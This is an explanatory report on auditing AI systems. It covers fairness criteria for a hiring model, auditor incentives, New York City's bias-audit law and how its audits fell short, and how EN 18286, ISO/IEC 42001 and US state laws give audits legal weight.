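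For the sample, the 1978 guidelines call for examining the selection process as a whole first. This makes sense for applicants, since a woman loses her chance of the job whether the licence question or the model excludes her. But the overall figure would be unfair to the model's developer, who did not write that question. An auditor could report both this figure and one for the model alone, provided the report labels each one clearly.

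*The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) found many ambiguities in how people define and use the rule. Even "applicant" needs a definition, because the firm could count everyone who started the form or only those who submitted it.

### Writing a criterion with a yes or no answer

ISO/IEC TR 24027 advises making requirements testable, so that an evaluator can determine whether the system complies. "The model shall treat men and women fairly" is not a usable criterion, because two auditors could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the model complies. "The firm shall consider bias" is too weak, since almost any firm could meet it.

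For the hiring tool, a usable criterion has to specify the people, the period, the source of the data, the calculation and the limit. The auditor and the firm could agree on two:

1. Among all applicants the model scored from March to August 2026, women's shortlisting rate shall be at least 0.80 times men's. The auditor shall calculate this from the model's log, without rounding.
2. Among those applicants whom the recruiters marked as qualified under the written definition, the shortlisting rates for men and women shall differ by at most 5 percentage points.

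The answer to the first is no, because 0.70 is less than 0.80. The answer to the second is yes.

The criteria include the words "without rounding" because a ratio of 0.796 would otherwise pass in a report with two decimal places and fail in one with three. The criteria also need a rule for uncertainty, since as written they apply to the figures in the sample. The auditor could instead fail the model only if the evidence clearly shows a breach, or pass it only if the evidence clearly shows compliance. An employer would probably prefer the first rule, and a group representing applicants the second. A small sample helps the employer under the first rule, because a wide interval makes a breach harder to prove.

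The parties should sign the criteria before anyone calculates the results. Signing first does not completely prevent manipulation, because the firm may already have tested its model privately and proposed the measure on which the model did well. The auditor can ask for all earlier tests and record any refusal.

### How two competent auditors can disagree

Suppose the firm hires two auditors and gives them the same data. The first cares mainly about whether women get a chance of an interview and distrusts the recruiters' labels, so she chooses the impact ratio and reports a fail. The second notes that the draft of TS 12791 compares how correct a system's outputs are for different groups. He thinks this points to error rates, so he chooses equal opportunity and reports a pass.

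Neither has made a mistake in the arithmetic or departed from the ISO/IEC documents, provided both record their reasons. They could disagree even if they used the same measure:

| Criterion | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The impact ratio in the sample is at least 0.80 | 0.70 | No |
| The 95% interval for the impact ratio is not entirely below 0.80 | 0.56 to 0.88 | Yes |
| The gap in true positive rates in the sample is at most 5 points | 0 points | Yes |
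| The 95% interval for that gap stays within 5 points of zero | About −10 to +10 points | No |

The first auditor has the stronger case because of the 40 women with career breaks. The pass on equal opportunity depends on a definition that the firm has not justified, whereas the impact ratio needs only a count of who applied and who made the shortlist. If the firm could show that supervisors without a break perform better, the second auditor's result would deserve more weight. The low impact ratio would then point to an earlier problem, such as where the firm advertises.

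### A finding that discloses the choices

An auditor who reported only "pass" or "fail" would hide all of this. A fuller finding need not be long:

> The model did not meet criterion 1, which requires an impact ratio of at least 0.80. From March to August 2026 it shortlisted 180 of 600 men (30%) and 84 of 400 women (21%), a ratio of 0.70. The 95% interval is 0.56 to 0.88, so the long-run ratio could be above the minimum, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The model met criterion 2 (equal opportunity), which allows a gap of up to 5 points, but only under the firm's definition of "qualified". It shortlisted 156 of 240 qualified men and 78 of 120 qualified women, 65% of each group, though the true gap could be about 10 points in either direction. The definition excludes people who have taken a career break. If the 40 women it excluded for this reason count as qualified, the women's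 rate is at most 52.5% and the model does not meet the criterion. The firm gave no evidence that a break affects performance in the job. The firm proposed the groups and criterion 2, the auditor added criterion 1, and both signed the criteria before the auditor received the data. The 0.80 minimum follows US hiring guidelines that were under review at the time, and the firm set the 5-point limit itself. No ISO, IEC, IEEE or NIST document sets either limit. The data came from the firm's own log, and the auditor compared 50 entries with the original applications. The auditor did not test for differences by race, age or disability, and did not assess the licence question that applicants answer before the model scores them.

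The finding gives the counts as well as the percentages, so a rejected applicant's lawyer or a works council could apply a different limit without asking the firm for more data.

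## How a passed audit can mislead

An audit report can be accurate in every line and still mislead its readers about the system. The table lists five ways this could happen with the warehouse hiring tool, and what a careful reader would notice.

| Problem | How it could arise | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | The auditor compares men with women but ignores age | The report omits groups or uses that matter to applicants |
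| The client picks and pays the auditor | The firm drops a strict auditor and hires a lenient one | The firm has changed auditors without giving a reason, or the report does not say who chose and paid them |
| Paperwork in place of behaviour | The auditor reads the fairness policy but never examines the tool's scores | The evidence consists of policies and interviews, with no test results |
| Outdated standard | The criteria cover tools that rank applications, but this one now also interviews people | No criterion covers something the tool does |
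| Changed model | The vendor retrains the model in June, after an audit in March | The version in the report is missing or differs from the one in use |

### What happens when the client stops choosing the auditor

Companies normally choose and pay their own certifiers, so a strict certifier may lose the next contract to a lenient one. Accreditation and ISO/IEC 42006 do not change this arrangement.

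*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Each plant in the study had to submit a yearly environmental audit by a private firm that the plant hired and paid. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, which suggests that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

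The experiment covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system, and the others got a new one with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

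The researchers also repeated measurements at some plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported 93% of readings for particulate matter, an air pollutant, as within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings exceeded it. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would look plausible.

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut such false reports by 80%, to about 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from finding more honest auditors.

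The plants also responded, cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, so anyone who looked only at passes and fails would have missed the improvement.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they had not assigned it at random. The regulator also had real power, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off electricity or other utilities to about a tenth of the plants. Making the audits more honest might have changed much less if nobody had acted on them.

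An AI scheme could copy this design most easily where an audit produces a number that someone else can measure again. A second team could recalculate the hiring tool's impact ratio from its log, or ask the housing chatbot the same 400 questions. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor's judgements, such as whether a company's risk assessment was adequate, would be harder to repeat.

### Whether certified firms perform better

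ISO 14001, on environmental management, and ISO 9001, on quality management, are much older than ISO/IEC 42001 but work in a similar way. Researchers who compare certified firms with uncertified ones have to separate the effect of certification from selection, since well-run firms may be more likely to seek a certificate.

In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash used data on more than 3,000 US facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act to test whether ISO 14001 certification reduces emissions. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the others did, even after the researchers allowed for past emissions, past violations and the decision to seek certification.

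*Quality Management and Job Quality* (David Levine and Michael Toffel, 2010) examined ISO 9001 adoption in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Companies that adopted the standard were more likely to survive than similar companies without it, and their sales, employment and pay grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not. Matching cannot remove every difference between companies. For example, an ambitious new manager might both seek a certificate and improve the company in other ways.

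These studies give some reason to think that management certificates reflect more than paperwork. But they concern emissions, injuries and sales, not AI, and there appears to be no comparable study of ISO/IEC 42001. Researchers could run one by giving the same test applications to many vendors' hiring tools, then repeating the test after some of the vendors had been certified. If the certified vendors' tools improved no more than the others, certification probably had little effect on the tools.

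### New York City's bias audits

More evidence exists about the AI audits required by New York City's Local Law 144, which has been in force since July 2023 and covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. Every year, an employer must have an independent auditor calculate the tool's impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also post a summary on its website and notify candidates.

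*Null Compliance* (2024) describes an early check of how many employers had posted audits and notices. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the figures may differ for warehouse or restaurant jobs.

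The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, some may have hidden the audit in an obscure part of their website, and others may have decided that the law did not apply to them. The researchers wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not cover them. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether one was required.

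The law's design contributed to this in several ways. An employer needs an audit only if it relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two firms use the same model. The first gives the model's score a weight of 45%, an interview 40% and references 15%, so it needs an audit. The second gives the interview 45% and the score 40%, so it doesn't need one, provided the score cannot overrule people's decisions. An applicant has no way to find out which firm needs the audit.

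The city also has no central register of audits, and it relies on complaints from applicants who may not know that a tool assessed them. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most about $550,000 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, but a low published ratio could help someone sue under other laws, so some employers may think it safer not to publish.

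Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This could explain why only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.80, although auditors thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half get a poor result. If 19 employers with good results publish them but only one with a poor result does, 95% of the published audits will look good.

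### What official reviewers found

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

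The department had reviewed 32 posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They said the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. An employer could therefore have been breaking the law even though the department had accepted its audit.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. A demonstration would let officials compare an audit report with what the tool does. By November 2026 the department had a new commissioner and more money and staff, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicted more aggressive enforcement by the department in general. Both accounts come from law firms that advise employers and have something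 to gain from warning them.

### What the published audits left out

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for every audit under the law up to early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. Some reports contained little or no evidence about the employer that posted them.

The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. It also allows artificial test data when there is not enough real data, and 16% of the reports used such data. At least one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. That kind of test would tend to find similar rates for every group even if the real tool rejected all women.

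Missing information caused trouble in many more audits. In 83% of them, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.90, and another 40 applicants did not state their sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the limits for such cases by assigning all the missing people to one group and leaving the other groups' rates unchanged:

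- If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them, it selected 45 of 140 women (32.1%), and the ratio is 0.64.
- If all 40 were women and the tool selected them, it selected 85 of 140 women (60.7%), and the ratio is 1.21.

By this method, 70% of the ratios in the audits that disclosed how many people were missing could have been below 0.80. The researchers acknowledged that this assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others, the share fell to 28%.

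The calculation could also hide a difference between groups. For tools that give scores, the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers often choose a higher cut-off. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. But if the firm interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, the ratio is 0.33.

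The other feature is the choice of comparison group. Under the law's formula no ratio should exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one that did. This generally happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Suppose the group with the highest rate is at 60%, but the auditor excludes it and uses the next highest, at 50%. A group with a rate of 45% then gets a ratio of 0.90 instead of 0.75.

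The required scope is also narrow. The law does not cover age or disability, so a tool that rejected everyone over 50 could still have excellent results in the audit. Auditors may also omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which in practice often left out Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

Despite these gaps, one auditor reported that tools had "passed", even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. Another audit, based entirely on test data, showed every result in green. These were the auditors' own verdicts, since the law sets no pass mark.

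### When the model or the standard goes out of date

An annual audit does not cover the later versions of a model that the vendor retrains every few months. The audits in New York often lacked a version number, so researchers could not tell whether a tool had changed between 2023 and 2024. Some of the 2024 reports also appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports.

A buyer can reduce this problem with a contract that requires a new test whenever the vendor retrains the model, changes the cut-off or adds a function. The old report should also stay online. Some employers and auditors in New York posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the earlier report that readers would need for comparison.

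Repeating the test does not help if the standard is out of date. An ISO standard takes years to write, but ChatGPT went through several models and gained the ability to handle images in less than a year. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) cites these changes in arguing that an audit standard suited to ChatGPT at its launch in 2022 would have been completely inadequate by the end of 2023.

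A model's risks can change even if the model stays the same. In early 2023, programmers released AutoGPT, which used several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. According to Manheim and colleagues, no internal audit of the underlying model had tested for this use. An auditor could have followed the existing criteria perfectly and missed this use.

A developer that knows the questions in a fixed test can benefit even if it never trains a model on them. OpenAI had access to many of the questions and answers in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. A developer with such access could try several versions of a model and release the one that scores best.

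General requirements last longer than specific ones. "The company shall monitor its system after release" will still make sense in ten years, while a list of 400 test questions might be obsolete in one. But a general requirement is easier to meet with paperwork, so a standard that never needs revision may require very little.

### A board that keeps revising the criteria

Manheim and colleagues propose an AI Audit Standards Board, a permanent body that would keep updating what auditors check and how. They compare it with the independent bodies that set rules for financial accounting, aviation, nuclear energy and medicines. An earlier version of the paper, *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024), called the creation of auditing standards "actively harmful" because it produces inconsistent rules that quickly go out of date. The 2025 version says only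 that current approaches can be harmful.

Under the proposal, auditors would examine the whole process, from the collection of training data to monitoring after release. For example, before training a model, a developer would write down what it expected the model to be able to do. The auditor would compare this prediction with the finished model, and an unexpected ability could be a reason for further tests. Auditors would also look at a company's safety culture, as in US aviation, where assessments include asking employees how important safety is in their work. People harmed by AI systems would help decide what auditors check.

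A board could have responded to AutoGPT within weeks by telling auditors to test what a model does when other software runs it repeatedly. But the proposal has several weaknesses:

- **Moving criteria.** A company might prepare for one set of criteria and face another. Results from different years would also be hard to compare. The board could limit this by keeping a stable core of requirements, changing only the tests and giving every version a date and a transition period.
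- **Less time for outsiders.** Groups with little money already struggle to follow slow committees. Monthly revisions would be harder still for them, so the board would probably have to pay some of them to take part.
- **Industry influence.** Much of the expertise is in AI companies, and a single powerful board would be an attractive target for their lobbyists. Manheim and colleagues themselves cite the regulation of medicines as a warning about such influence.
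- **No power of its own.** Unless a law, a regulator or large customers insisted on its criteria, companies could ignore the board or choose an easier standard.
- **The same commercial pressure.** Better criteria do not stop a client from choosing a lenient auditor. The United States put the auditors of public companies under an oversight body in 2002, but Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform there or elsewhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

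A board would be more convincing if it also assigned auditors, paid them from a common fund and had someone repeat a sample of their tests. The Gujarat experiment supports that combination, at least for factories. The case for the board itself rests mainly on comparisons with other industries, so a trial with one kind of product, such as hiring tools, would be a sensible first step.

### Questions to ask of a certificate or report

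Buyers should ask these questions before they sign a contract, when the seller has most reason to answer.

1. Who chose and paid the auditor, and could the client have kept a bad result private? If it could, ask whether it commissioned any other audits.
2. Did anyone independent of the auditor repeat part of the work, and did they get the same result?
3. What result would have counted as a failure? Ask too whether this auditor has ever failed a client.
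4. Did the auditor test the system or only read documents about it?
5. Did the data come from this company's own use of the system, from several companies or from an artificial test?
6. How many people did the auditor leave out, and why? A ratio based on 200 applicants means little if another 2,000 are missing.
7. Does the measure match the way the company uses the system, including its actual cut-off?
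8. Which version did the auditor examine, and what has changed since?
9. What can the system do now that the standard's authors did not consider?
10. What did the company change because of the audit? If it changed nothing, ask to see the list of problems the auditor found.

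## What legal weight a passed audit carries

A certificate has legal force only when a law, a contract or a court refers to the standard it is based on.

| Route | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation in law | An official text names the standard and attaches a consequence to following it | The EU presumes that a company following a cited standard meets the matching legal duty |
| Safe harbour or defence | A company that broke a law can avoid liability, partly because it followed a standard | Texas gives such a defence to some companies that follow a recognised AI risk framework |
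| Procurement | A contract turns the standard into a duty owed to the buyer | A housing office requires its chatbot supplier to stay certified |
| Reasonable care | A court compares a company's conduct with the standard to decide whether it was negligent | A tenant sues over a wrong answer |

### From the AI Act to a presumption of conformity

The EU has the most formal version of the first route. If the vendor of the warehouse hiring tool wants to sell it in Europe, the vendor's legal position depends on five steps, most of which it does not control.

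1. The AI Act sets the duties. It classes hiring tools as high-risk, and Articles 9 to 15 cover matters such as risk management, data, logging and human oversight. Article 17 requires the provider to run a quality management system. The wording is general: Article 15 demands an "appropriate level of accuracy" without giving a number.
2. The European Commission asks for standards. It sent its first request in May 2023 and updated it in 2025. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas, from risk management to conformity assessment. Without such a request, the Commission cannot cite a standard later, as CEN-CENELEC's *From policy to practice* (2026) explains.
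3. JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes a draft, and the national standards bodies comment and vote on it.
4. The Commission checks whether the finished standard matches the law. An annex shows which clause of the standard covers which legal requirement.
5. The Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, it is a harmonised standard with legal effect, and a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity.

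Without the presumption, the vendor has to show the authorities why its own methods satisfy the law. The presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who then have to show that the methods don't. It extends only to the requirements that the standard covers, so an auditor should read the annex first.

Harmonised standards are voluntary, and a provider can comply in another way. But *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), a study based on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, calls these standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance. A small vendor would probably find it cheaper to follow a cited standard than to pay lawyers to defend its own method.

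The third step has become faster and less thorough. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that for AI standards a successful public enquiry could replace the final formal vote. If the committee skips the vote, comments from the enquiry are held until the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Companies could therefore rely for years on a text with a defect that a consumer group had pointed out during the enquiry.

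### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

ISO and IEC standards can enter this route because CEN and CENELEC have agreements with them, including the Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO. A European standard can refer to an international one or adopt it in full. The Commission prefers international standards where they fit the law.

It decided that ISO/IEC 42001 did not, because the standard's goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system in the AI Act. adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter article on the European draft, explains that "quality" there means compliance with the whole Act, which is a product safety law. ISO/IEC 42001 starts from the organisation's own objectives, whereas Article 17 of the Act lists what the provider's system must contain, including a strategy for complying with the Act and a procedure for reporting serious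 incidents to the authorities.

JTC 21 therefore wrote a separate standard, drafted as prEN 18286. The public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, and 17 partner and liaison organisations could comment, including Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The process took almost three and a half years from the first request.

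On 30 July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called EN 18286 the first harmonised European standard for the AI Act. The Commission did not cite the standard until 11 weeks later, so a company that conformed to it in August had no presumption of conformity yet.

ISO/IEC 42001 is now also a European standard, but the "EN" in its name can mislead in the same way, because the standard gives no presumption of conformity without a citation in the Official Journal. The hiring tool's vendor can reuse much of its ISO/IEC 42001 work, such as its internal audits, but it should not tell customers that the certificate meets Article 17.

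### Where the other standards stand

In late 2026, EN 18286 was the only one of JTC 21's main standards for the AI Act that had been cited. The others were still drafts. The July entries in the table come from *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list by Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité.

| Standard | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
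| prEN 18228 | Risk management | German comment period ended on 11 November 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Submitted to public enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Under development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Under development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Submitted to enquiry in May 2026, with publication forecast for January 2027 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Under development in July 2026 |
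| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Under development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Under development in July 2026 |

The risk management draft addresses one complaint about ISO/IEC 42001 by excluding risks faced by organisations from its scope, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management*. But like ISO/IEC 42001, the draft lets providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, though these must be objective.

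CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on logging, *prEN 18229-1* (2026), has separate clauses for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a station. They cover the period of use, the reference database, the input data and the people who review a match. An auditor could check the log of a single match for each of these.

### More time, and a fallback

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing late standards and slow preparations by national authorities. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

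Even the new dates may leave little time. EN 18286 took almost nine months to get from the end of its enquiry to citation. If the risk management standard takes as long, counting from 11 November 2026, the Commission will cite it in early August 2027. The hiring tool's vendor would then have about four months to adapt.

The Commission can write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if a standard is late, does not follow the Commission's request, or deals inadequately with fundamental rights. Complying with these specifications also gives a presumption of conformity. Under a recital in the Act (Springlex, 2024, an unofficial copy), the Commission should first consider whether a delay is due to the standard's technical complexity. Common specifications are harder to ignore than standards because a provider that departs from them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

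If the vendor lawfully puts its hiring tool on the EU market before 2 December 2027, it can generally keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design. An auditor should therefore establish when the first copy went on sale and what the vendor has changed since.

### What a company can claim under EN 18286

Until the duties start to apply in December 2027, the vendor can only say that it is preparing for them. After that, it could accurately say that its quality management system conforms to EN 18286:2026 and is therefore presumed to meet the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers. It could not say that its hiring tool "complies with the AI Act", because an audit against EN 18286 does not test the tool.

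An AI system gains the AI Act's presumption of conformity by meeting the standard, not by holding a certificate. Providers of hiring tools assess themselves under the Act, so the law does not require a certifier's opinion, though it is useful evidence. Providers of biometric systems can avoid assessment by a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a government, only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications.

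A similar rule applies to some products with their own safety laws. If such a law lets manufacturers skip outside assessment by following harmonised standards, they may do so only if they have also followed standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system itself. In late 2026, no manufacturer could do this with harmonised standards, because the only one cited covered quality management.

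Suppose the vendor holds an EN 18286 certificate and a regulator receives complaints from older women whom the tool rejected. The regulator still has several ways to act:

- It can show that the vendor wrote the required procedures but did not follow them.
- It can examine the tool's data and accuracy under Articles 10 and 15, where EN 18286 gives no presumption.
- It can order the vendor to fix a tool that complies with the Act but still puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk.

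A government or the European Parliament can also object to the standard itself. The Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation, which would narrow or end the presumption.

The vendor's presumption may also be open to challenge on quality management, which is in Article 17. The recitals in the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* describe the Act's presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. The 2026 amendment refers to a presumption for both groups of duties, which supports treating Article 17 in the same way, but a lawyer for a rejected applicant might still argue that the presumption doesn't cover it.

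Two other changes in the 2026 amendment affect what an auditor should expect. Small and medium-sized providers can use a simplified quality management system, so limited documentation from a 20-person firm is not necessarily a failure. A system that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

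### Two court rulings on harmonised standards

Private bodies write and sell harmonised standards, but the law gives them effect, so the EU Court of Justice has had to decide their legal status.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice ruled that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, so the court can interpret it. The court gave weight to the Commission's role in requesting the standard and publishing its reference. The case arose after a builder bought crushed rock from Irish Asphalt and blamed cracks in a Dublin building on pyrite, a mineral that can make rock swell. The contract required rock that met an Irish standard, which implemented a European harmonised standard.

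But the court also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind the Irish court in deciding whether the rock was fit for sale under national contract law. A hiring firm that buys a tool from a vendor with an EN 18286 certificate could therefore still sue if the tool did not do what the contract promised.

The second case, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), was about who may read these standards. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, and a lower EU court agreed. The Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure because harmonised standards form part of EU law, and people need to be able to read the law to know their rights and check whether others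 are following it.

The ruling has not made standards free in general. It concerned a request for documents that the Commission held, and the court did not decide whether harmonised standards can be copyrighted. National bodies still sell them, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the risk management draft at prices starting from 173.40 euros. ISO and IEC have a lot to lose, since many European standards reproduce their texts. In December 2024 they asked the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision to release some of these standards.

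Someone rejected by an AI hiring tool can rely on the ruling to request EN 18286 from the Commission, because the Commission has cited that standard. The argument is much weaker for ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission has not cited, even though the vendor may mention both standards in its advertising. The ruling also gives standards bodies a new reason to keep their texts out of harmonised standards, which could leave JTC 21 with more to write itself.

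### State laws in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act's presumption. Some states refer to standards in their AI laws, with quite different effects.

| | Colorado, as passed in 2024 | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards in the law | AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent framework | NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework | National and international standards in general |
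| Effect | Part of a defence | Part of a defence | A duty to publish how the company uses them |
| What a company may claim | It followed a named framework, and found and fixed the problem itself | It substantially followed a framework, and its own review found the problem | It has described its approach |
| What the state can dispute | Whether the company really followed the framework and fixed the problem | The same, and whether the review found the problem | Whether the description is true and the company follows it |

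Colorado's law made the strongest link to these standards. It required companies that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to run a risk management programme, with the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks. A company that broke the law had a defence if it had found and cured the violation, for example through internal review, and otherwise followed one of those frameworks. The legislature postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026 and reopened the law that year, so anyone relying on the 2024 defence would need to check that it is still in the text in force.

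The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bans developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Unequal results alone do not prove intent. Suppose an engineer secretly programs a tenant-screening tool to reject people of one religion. The company can avoid liability if its internal review discovers this and it otherwise "substantially complies" with NIST's generative AI profile or a similar framework. If the state's attorney general first learns of it from a tenant, following the framework is not enough, though the company has 60 days to cure the violation before the attorney general can sue.

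The Texas defence will be hard to apply. NIST's documents contain no pass-or-fail requirements, so a court would have to decide what substantial compliance means. A company that wants to use the defence should turn the relevant outcomes into testable requirements in advance. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would help because the standard is internationally recognised, but the attorney general could argue that the certificate did not cover the tenant-screening tool.

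The law also refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile. If NIST removes a passage because the White House orders it to, the content of the Texas defence changes without a vote in the Texas legislature. The company's file should therefore record which version was current on each date.

Supporters of such defences argue that they encourage companies to look for problems by rewarding those that find them. The defences could also reward companies for paperwork alone. Texas reduces that risk by requiring a company to have actually found a problem, so it cannot escape liability with only a certificate and written policies.

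California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, offers no defence of this kind. It applies to developers of frontier models, which are trained with very large amounts of computing power. Developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe its developer's approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practice.

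SB 53's clause on standards does not name ISO, IEEE or NIST, and the law does not require certification. A developer can cite an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as part of its response to that clause, but it cannot claim that the certificate satisfies SB 53, which also requires the developer's framework to cover matters such as how it assesses dangerous capabilities. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its own framework or publishes a materially misleading statement about it. An auditor could therefore check each mention of a standard in the framework against the developer's records.

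The federal government has tried to override such laws. An executive order of December 2025 singled out Colorado's law for criticism and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Only an act of Congress or a court ruling can override a state law, so a company that stops complying because of the order alone would take a considerable risk.

Federal law also limits what companies can say about standards. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission required accessiBe, a software company, to pay $1 million over allegations that it falsely claimed its AI tool could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a widely used standard for making sites usable by disabled people. A vendor that advertises a "certified unbiased" hiring tool based on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could face a similar case.

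### Contracts and negligence claims

Most buyers can set binding requirements by contract without waiting for a law. A housing office can use its contract to require that the chatbot's supplier hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covering the chatbot and report any suspension within five days, and that the chatbot answer at most 5% of test questions wrongly in each language. If the certifier suspends the certificate and the supplier hides it, the office can claim a breach without proving that any tenant was harmed. Public buyers in the EU that ask for quality certificates must also accept equivalent ones from other member states, so a tender should describe what the certificate has to show.

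A supplier that passes the audit may claim only that it meets the contract. A data protection authority or an equality body is not a party to the contract, so it can apply the law as if the contract did not exist. Tenants usually cannot enforce the contract unless it gives them that right.

A standard can matter in a negligence claim even if nobody agreed to it beforehand. If a tenant in the United States sues the supplier over a wrong answer, the court will ask whether the supplier took reasonable care. Following a recognised standard is evidence of reasonable care and ignoring one is evidence against it, but neither usually settles the matter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a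 whole industry can fall short of reasonable care.

A certified supplier could lose on the same reasoning. Its ISO/IEC 42001 records might show that it knew 11% of its system's answers in Somali were wrong and accepted this because its own limit was 15%. The tenant's lawyer would then use those records as evidence against the supplier.

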